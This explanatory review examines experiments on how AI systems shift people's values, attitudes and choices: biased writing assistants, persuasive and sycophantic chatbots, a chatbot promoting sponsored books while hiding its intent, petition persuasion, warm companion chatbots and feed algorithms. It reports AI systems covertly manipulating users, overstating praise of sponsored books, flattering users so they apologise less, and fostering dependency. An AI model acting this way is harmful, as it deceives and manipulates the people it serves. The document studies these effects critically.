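In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and, as instructed, tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, the controls, it chatted about neutral topics such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

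Following its instructions, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It picked a direction at random only when the rating was exactly 5.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
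| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued, both up and down, and stayed there. Some of that movement would have happened anyway because ratings are imprecise, as Chen and Risen pointed out about experiments on choice. Someone who would usually rate an act 6 but happens to rate it 7 will probably give a lower rating next time. High ratings therefore tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot nearly always argued in the direction the ratings would have drifted without it.

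The neutral conversations don't correct for this in the main analysis, because the control ratings included both high and low ones. As the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes partly cancelled out. But for the ratings the chatbot tried to change, the researchers counted both kinds of movement as signs of persuasion.

Teng and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison in their supplementary material, splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Immediately after the conversations, high ratings fell more when the chatbot argued for leniency than they did in the controls, and low ratings rose more when it argued for strictness. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for high ratings was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

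The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is much weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the control group fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the control ratings moved closer to the chatbot group's. They don't report how these matched groups compared in total change from the first rating to the follow-up, which would be a better test. For low ratings, the two groups' changes after the session didn't differ significantly, and that comparison involved only about 20 people.

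Even the immediate effect may not show that people followed the chatbot's arguments. Apart from ratings of exactly 5, the chatbot only pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Discussing a case for five minutes might moderate someone's view even with a neutral partner, and the control conversations can't rule this out because they were about other things. The immediate effects are also smaller than the *d* = 0.83 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness that Teng and colleagues report. Dividing the change in the average ratings by the spread of those ratings gives about 0.6 and 0.95.

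The experiment measured attitudes to particular acts, although the paper's title refers to "moral values". The chatbot was instructed to raise points such as the harm an act might cause or the pressure someone was under. A participant who became more lenient towards the manager may have come to believe he had a good reason for the promotion, while caring about fairness as much as before. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. Those ratings shifted modestly at first, but there was no overall effect two weeks later.

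People in Teng and colleagues' study found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The researchers conclude from this that people were unaware of the influence, but people can like a lawyer and find her convincing while knowing whose side she is on. To measure awareness, the researchers would have needed to ask whether the chatbot had favoured one side.

### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

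A writing assistant puts its points into sentences that the user may adopt, unlike a chatbot that argues with the user openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, the forerunner of the recent work on such assistants, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help, and the rest used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

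Afterwards, 45 per cent of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written without help. The effects on attitudes were *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Both were less than half the effect on what people wrote, which was about 0.5, so some participants evidently wrote things they didn't go on to endorse.

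Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the task, because stating an opinion before writing might have made them stick to it. The assistants affected these answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Since the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, the most likely explanation is that some misremembered their earlier opinion, like the students who forgot that they had once supported busing.

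Members of the same team later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some used an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks earlier,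 which filled the main gap in the 2023 study.

Attitudes shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The shift included people who hadn't accepted any suggestions, who made up about 30 per cent of those with an assistant in the first experiment. In the second experiment, the attitudes of people who wrote without AI did not shift from their earlier answers.

These experiments measured attitudes, but the suggestions included arguments that could change beliefs. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A person who accepts that argument has changed their belief about the law, but may not care any more than before about the lives of convicted murderers.

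The list of arguments tested how much the information alone could explain. It had less effect than the assistant, so some of the influence seems to come from writing with the assistant. But people may have read the list less carefully than the suggestions, which kept appearing as they wrote. Rahman and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation, since a chatbot may hold people's attention better than a page of text.

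### How a suggestion becomes part of an opinion

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session so they could explain what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

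People writing without an assistant pause to search their memory for something to say. In this study, a suggestion appeared within a couple of seconds, and participants read it instead. One participant, a trained writer, started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing. Most people went from asking themselves what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. They often accepted it if it didn't contradict what they had planned to say, or if it was well written. They then shortened it, put it in their own words or added an example from their own life, but usually kept its main idea.

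Interviewees felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Another said the suggestions had made them think less about the benefits.

The larger set of sessions shows the same pattern. Addiction and distraction made up 19 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 15 per cent of the text its users produced. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied people's odds of writing about it by 4, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 50 per cent. It also multiplied their odds of writing about the topic in their own words by 1.65, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to 29 per cent.

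These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued what people had already typed, so someone who meant to write about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't strictly establish cause and effect. The differences between users of the favourable and critical assistants are more reliable, because the original researchers had randomly assigned people to the assistants.

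This process could explain why people who rejected every suggestion also changed their attitudes. Some interviewees argued against a suggestion, and so still wrote about the topic it had raised. Bem's idea that people learn their views from their own words may explain part of the effect, but it can't easily explain why someone whose own words opposed the assistant would shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. Besides self-perception and dissonance, she mentioned that one side's arguments might come to mind more easily after the task. That would be a change in attention, and it might fade as the one in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did.

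### Why warnings did not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In their second experiment, they warned some people about the bias before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026), British adults wrote a paragraph about a political issue, edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion, and chose between the two. They preferred the AI version 63 per cent of the time, in just over half of those cases because it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Other people who read both versions rated the writers' opinions about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the paragraph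 was AI-assisted. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to have this effect.

In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They were no more likely than the others to edit or reject the AI version. The warnings may have failed simply because people already knew about the drawbacks and thought the clearer prose was worth it. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, not whether the writers' own attitudes changed.

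That explanation doesn't work for the attitude shifts, since people gain nothing by letting an assistant change their mind about fracking. A likelier one is that the warnings gave people nothing specific to discard. People can stop believing a claim when they learn it is false, but those who learn that an assistant was biased may look back at its points, find them reasonable and keep them. To correct for the bias, they would need to think of the points it left out, which is much harder. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether warnings would work better next to each biased suggestion.

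### Repeat experiments and a null result

The basic finding about writing assistants has now appeared in three experiments covering six topics and successive versions of OpenAI's models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But four of the six researchers on the later paper had also worked on the first, so the later paper is not an independent replication. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants one-sided in all three experiments. In the 2023 study, 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. An ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect on most topics.

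Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that a chatbot's instructions made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions after talking with it. They had 200 people discuss three proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of a chatbot. One version put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident than those who talked to the one with no special instructions.

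This doesn't contradict the results on writing assistants. The sycophantic chatbots agreed with whoever they were talking to, so they gave people little reason to change sides. The study had no group that discussed the proposals without AI, so it can't show whether all four versions changed people's opinions equally often. And a count of changed opinions could miss people whose opinions became more extreme. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

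### Why the results differ

| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Value priorities | Attitudes to eight acts | Attitudes to social and political issues |
| Direction of the shift | Towards personal values, which nobody had asked for | Towards the middle of the scale, as instructed | Towards the position the researchers gave the assistant |
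| Last measurement | The next task: almost no difference | Two weeks later: still shifted, but matched high control ratings had also fallen | Soon after writing: still shifted |
| Evidence about awareness | Ratings of the chatbot did not predict who shifted | Ratings of how likable and convincing the chatbot was | Direct questions about the assistant's balance and influence |

The evidence on direction is strongest for writing assistants. Researchers chose the assistant's side without regard to each person's opinion, and in the 2023 study attitudes on the same question could move either way. Teng and colleagues chose the direction based on the first rating, which is why regression to the mean is such a problem for their study. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had no target, so the researchers could learn the direction only afterwards. A company that checked its chatbot's instructions for bias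 would have found nothing to explain the shift.

Only the studies of writing assistants asked people directly about their awareness of the bias. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of the people who used the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This result is hard to interpret because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. In the 2023 study, people were more likely to notice the bias when they disagreed with it, but even then only 30 per cent did.

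Most people also denied that the assistant had influenced them, and many of them may have been right. In the 2023 study, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who said that social media was good for society by 10 percentage points. It could have done that by changing the answers of only one person in ten. We can't tell from this result which of the people who denied being influenced were wrong.

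The results on persistence may differ partly because only Teng and colleagues repeated their original questions. They asked about the same eight acts after two weeks, so a participant who remembered a good argument about the manager, or just their last rating, could have given a similar answer. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. A shift in general values would have shown up only if it carried over to a different situation.

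Shifts in values sometimes last longer. Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, which still had a detectable effect four weeks later. That exercise had people persuade themselves of a particular value, whereas the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' own experiment named no values. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a position, so its effects could plausibly last longer. Teng and colleagues could have tested whether the conversations changed more than participants' opinions of the original eight acts by asking them to judge new acts after two weeks.

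## Can AI systems change what people buy, do and seek out?

Most of the experiments on values and attitudes relied on ratings, and people can change a rating without acting differently. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems change which products people choose, whether they sign petitions, and whether they want to use the system again. Such choices matter more than ratings to a shop or a political campaign, but they are harder to interpret because a change in behavior doesn't always reflect a change in what people want.

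### The sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or better suited to the reader than the others. Without any influence, people would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

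One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. In one of these groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it also tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of those three groups got a warning about this and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the chatbot had instructions to hide that it was doing this.

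| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

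The neutral chatbot did not lead significantly more people to choose a sponsored book than the search page did, so conversation alone made little difference. Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose one, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

That share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise. Salvi and colleagues also tested the two groups a few weeks apart, so other differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

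The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. Only 22 per cent of those who used the openly persuading chatbot reported bias, but 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Even with the warning and labels, only 40 per cent reported bias. This figure may understate how many people knew about the promotion, because some may have seen the labels but not thought of open advertising as bias.

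### Did the readers' tastes change?

At the end, participants could keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. About a third kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, since people would readily give up a book they didn't really want.

The results give this some support. The persuading chatbot led about 39 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than the search page did. If those 39 had been only half as likely as other shoppers to keep their books, the overall rate of keeping books would have fallen by about 6 points. Instead it rose by 4.6 points, and the data make a fall of more than 4.7 points unlikely. The shoppers the chatbot redirected therefore seem to have wanted their books about as much as the others did.

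But participants don't seem to have wanted their books very much. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to their book, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred two dollars. It is presumably easier to steer someone from one book they mildly want to another than to talk them out of a book they have been waiting for.

The chatbot could have changed what people chose without changing their tastes. Someone who loves crime novels may choose a sponsored thriller because the chatbot convinced them it is gripping. Their preference for that book would then be instrumental, meaning they want it as a way to get the kind of story they already enjoy.

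The chatbot's tactics fit this explanation. When it was openly persuading, it almost always praised sponsored books more highly than their catalogue descriptions justified, and often linked them to tastes the reader had mentioned. It also raised doubts about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the other books or to link the sponsored one to their tastes. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice, because the chatbot picked them to suit each conversation. Most of these tactics would give readers new beliefs about the books, and the short descriptions would draw attention away from the books that weren't sponsored. Linking a book to someone's tastes uses preferences they already have.

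The chatbot rarely gave provably false praise. More often, it made plausible claims about a book's reception that it could not have found in the catalogue. Checking these claims would have taken research, and even checking every one would not have revealed that the chatbot was playing down the other books.

Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the group with the openly persuading chatbot, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now took the money, while 5 people switched the other way. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. The researchers explain the drop as resentment of the manipulation, but some people who had trusted the chatbot's praise may have corrected a belief, since they now had a reason to doubt it.

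Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have liked the sound of the plot, whether or not the chatbot had been honest. Or choosing the book may have made them like it more, as in the experiments that followed Brehm's.

The chatbot in the experiment redirected people's choices, probably largely by changing their beliefs about the books. The experiment can't show whether anyone's taste in books changed, because nobody measured tastes before and after. It also covered only one shopping session and one kind of cheap product.

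### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to a leading AI model for about seven minutes. For most participants, the model argued for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of mother pigs. For the rest, it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Those who wanted to sign then had to enter their name and email address on a petition website.

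The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give the campaign an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of 50 pence to £4. Participants were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the campaign instead of moving it to another charity.

People's support for the petitions rose too, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of five models and three types of conversation. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

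Instructing the model to give facts about the issue changed attitudes more than other instructions did, but this advantage did not extend to signing the petition. In the first experiment, factual instructions raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the two had almost the same effect on signing. In the second experiment, the factual strategy changed attitudes most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

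### Is persuasion a change of belief?

In both experiments, attitudes changed more in the conversations from which participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but there was no such link between learning and signing. This suggests that people signed not only because they had learned something about the issue and changed their minds.

The results also depended on what people thought beforehand. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Those who already wanted a fairer voting system didn't need to learn more about it before signing, and may only have needed to be asked.

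One of the more successful strategies had people plan when, where and how they would act. It raised signing by 21.2 points, possibly by helping people act on a preference they already had. Another led people step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge, which raised signing by 20.6 points. Someone who had made that pledge might sign to be consistent, without wanting the reform any more than before.

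So a signature doesn't show that an AI system has changed what someone believes or wants about an issue, because the system may only have prompted an existing supporter to act. A study that measured only attitudes could miss this influence, even if it were large.

Belief may still play a part, since people might sign because they have come to believe that their signature will make a difference, which is a belief about the action rather than the issue. Information may also have helped to get signatures, since even the factual conversations produced many more than the neutral ones. But in every persuasive conversation the model was also trying to get the person to sign, so the experiments can't show what facts alone would have done.

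The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages across 15 combinations and 8 strategies, and with so few points, the first result is compatible with even a true correlation of 0.5. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to explain. Averages can hide links within individuals, so the people whose support grew may still have been more likely to sign. The researchers also paid participants, and signing a petition takes little effort. More demanding actions might depend more on what people believe.

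### Flattery and apologies

A chatbot can also affect what people do by telling them they have behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 leading models do this. They used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

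The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

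In the third experiment, people who talked to the flattering version felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 50 per cent of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

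Willingness to repair was measured by asking participants how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. This is slightly different from asking what they wanted. Someone who decides that they did nothing wrong will probably agree less, even if they want to keep the friendship as much as ever. The most natural reading is that flattery changed how people judged their own conduct, which gave them less reason to apologise. Participants may also have paid less attention to the other person, because the flattering replies mentioned that person and their point of view less often.

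The experiments had no neutral group, so the gap between the groups could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to design because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody checked who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The scales measured only what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

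In the third experiment, flattery also raised people's ratings of how likely they were to return to the chatbot with similar questions, by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. People who talked to the flattering version also trusted it more and thought its answers were better. But the other version told people they had behaved badly, so some of the difference may have come from not wanting to be criticized again. People may also have wanted to return because they believed the flattering advice was good, in which case they wanted the chatbot as a means to good advice.

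In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Those who were told it came from AI trusted it less, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

People may keep returning to something they no longer enjoy as much. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience brings, from "wanting", the motivation to seek it out again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it.

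Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this split in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal matters and the rest discussed British politics. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user. This method made it harder for users to change the model's manner than if it had been set by written instructions.

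The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average difference (warm minus cold) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, slightly faster for warm ones |
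| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, slightly faster for warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after the month |

Users of the warm versions therefore found them less engaging over time but grew sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues treat that sadness as a sign of wanting. Of all participants, 23 per cent liked their chatbot less over time while wanting it more, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one more for every 11 when warm conversations about personal matters are compared with cold ones about politics.

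The split between liking and wanting is less dramatic than it sounds. At the end of the month, people still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, so it is not surprising that they were sadder to lose them. Only the trends differed, with liking falling and wanting rising, and the researchers counted any such change, however small.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something is over without wanting to start again. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They were also about to finish a paid study, but so were users of the cold versions.

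The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could leave or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The rate was highest for a moderately warm version, but on average the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot, and the odds of their saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

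The question about future companionship gives better evidence of a changed preference. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random and asked the question before and after the month. The warm versions made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. Discussing personal matters had a similar effect, of 7.5 points. In the separate trial, a single session with a warm version had no significant effect a month later. The question was about AI companionship in general, so the result suggests that using one chatbot can increase people's interest in others. The effect was largest for the moderately warm version, and by the researchers' measure the typical model released in 2025 was nearly that warm.

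Even so, people were predicting what they would do, and new beliefs could explain part of the change. People who spent a month with a warm chatbot learned what AI companionship is like, and may have found it better than they expected. The warm versions also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 4.9 points, and someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may have a new reason to seek its company. If people came to believe that the chatbot was good for them, they would have had less evidence for that. Their mood improved slightly more after talking to a warm version, but that advantage faded, and after a month the warm versions had made no detectable difference to their emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

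## Do small influences add up over months of use?

Most experiments on AI influence last minutes or days, but people may use the same feed or chatbot for years. Suppose a jogger's wish to run marathons grows by half a point a week on a 100-point scale. The jogger couldn't feel the change from one week to the next, and it would be smaller than the ordinary variation in how people rate themselves on such a scale. After a year, the total increase could be 26 points.

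To notice that, the jogger would have to compare what they want now with what they wanted last year. But people tend to infer their old views from their current ones, so the jogger's memory of last year is likely to change too. Friends who use the same app aren't a reliable comparison either, because what they want may have changed in the same way.

Preferences also change without AI. Over the same year, the jogger has grown older and may have joined a running club or had a health scare, so the feed may not have caused all 26 points.

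### What it would take for shifts to add up

The figure of 26 points assumes that every weekly shift lasts. Let *s* be the shift in one week and *r* the share of the accumulated change that survives until the next. After *n* weeks, the total is

*s* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

The total keeps growing if nothing fades (*r* = 1) and levels off at *s* ÷ (1 − *r*) if anything does. The table applies this to the jogger's half-point a week. Its last row covers a feed that pushes in a random direction each week.

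| What happens to the weekly shifts | Total after a year |
|---|---|
| They last | 26 points |
| A tenth of the total fades each week | About 5 points, with almost no further growth |
| Half of the total fades each week | 1 point |
| They last, but their direction is random | Typically 3 or 4 points, in either direction |

After the first week, the shift is half a point in every row, so a single-session experiment can't distinguish these cases. Fading is common in the longer experiments. For example, the shift that Strandberg and colleagues produced in political views shrank by about half in a week. But shifts could also grow if a changed taste leads a feed to show more of the same.

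### Repetition in the laboratory

In at least one experiment, an AI system's influence grew with repetition. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained image-recognition software on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

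A new group judged 300 sets, giving their own answer each time before they saw the software's. They answered "more sad" about 50 per cent of the time before they started using the software, 51 per cent in the first block of trials with it, and 61 per cent in the last. The software's answer to a set couldn't have affected their own answer to it, so they must have been carrying over what they had learned from earlier sets. People who saw other people's answers instead of the software's didn't become more biased.

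The software exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot gave it correct answers with a 3 per cent lean towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 per cent. When they gave it random answers with the same lean, it called every set "more sad", since nothing else in the data helped it predict the answer. Clicks and purchases are noisy too, so a system that learns from them might exaggerate a slight lean in the same way, but the experiment didn't test either.

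The study also tested judgements rather than preferences. Each set of faces had a right answer, and participants came to give the wrong one more often. Learning from software that seems reliable is reasonable, and people who worked with accurate software got better at the task. Among those who worked with the biased software, the bias would presumably have stopped growing once it matched the software's 65 per cent. Someone whose tastes drift has no right answer to return to, and it is less clear where the drift would stop.

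### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a real feed can shift political views over weeks comes from an experiment on X. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

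The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed where they were.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
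| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the four changes in the first column are statistically significant. Switching the algorithm on made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of all the political questions. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

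The question about priorities comes closest to measuring a preference, because participants had to rank policy areas. But someone who moves crime up the list may care more about it, may now believe that crime is rising, or may just have seen more posts about it. The other two political questions measure attitudes.

The difference between the two columns matters most for whether influences last. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured posts by conservative activists, and that people who switched it on began to follow such accounts. By the end, their time-ordered feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would keep seeing their posts. An influence can therefore last even if its effect on a person's mind would soon fade, because the person has changed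 their surroundings in ways that renew it.

This explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one. People who had chosen the time-ordered feed before the experiment were older and better educated. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but these people may have differed in other ways too. The researchers asked about political views only once after the switch, so the shift could have built up over seven weeks or appeared in the first few days and then stopped.

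The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party loyalty might also change over a period much longer than a few weeks. That would require the effects to accumulate, and the experiment provides no evidence that they do.

### Experiments that found little or nothing

Switching off the algorithm on X had no detectable effect on political views, even though the group that switched it off was three times as large as the group that switched it on. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had the same result. We would expect these results if the platforms' algorithms had already changed people's views and the changes had lasted, but also if the algorithms had never changed anyone's views.

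Surveys of individuals might miss effects on the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modeled how people interact on a social media platform and found that a time-ordered feed made the debate less segregated. But people can mix more with the other side without changing what they want.

The most thorough test of video recommendations also found little effect on attitudes. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that YouTube led people from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons, and did much the same with political videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the political part of this claim in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), which reports four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and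 filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the previous video, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives, for example, chose liberal videos about 12 percentage points less often. But picking at random from the recommendations would have produced roughly the same drop, so this isn't evidence that their tastes changed.

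Attitudes to the two policies hardly moved, except in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives and some moderates slightly more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed series of videos, and it made no difference whether the videos became more extreme. The method could detect persuasion, because moderates who had to start with a conservative video sometimes ended up more conservative than those who had to start with a liberal one.

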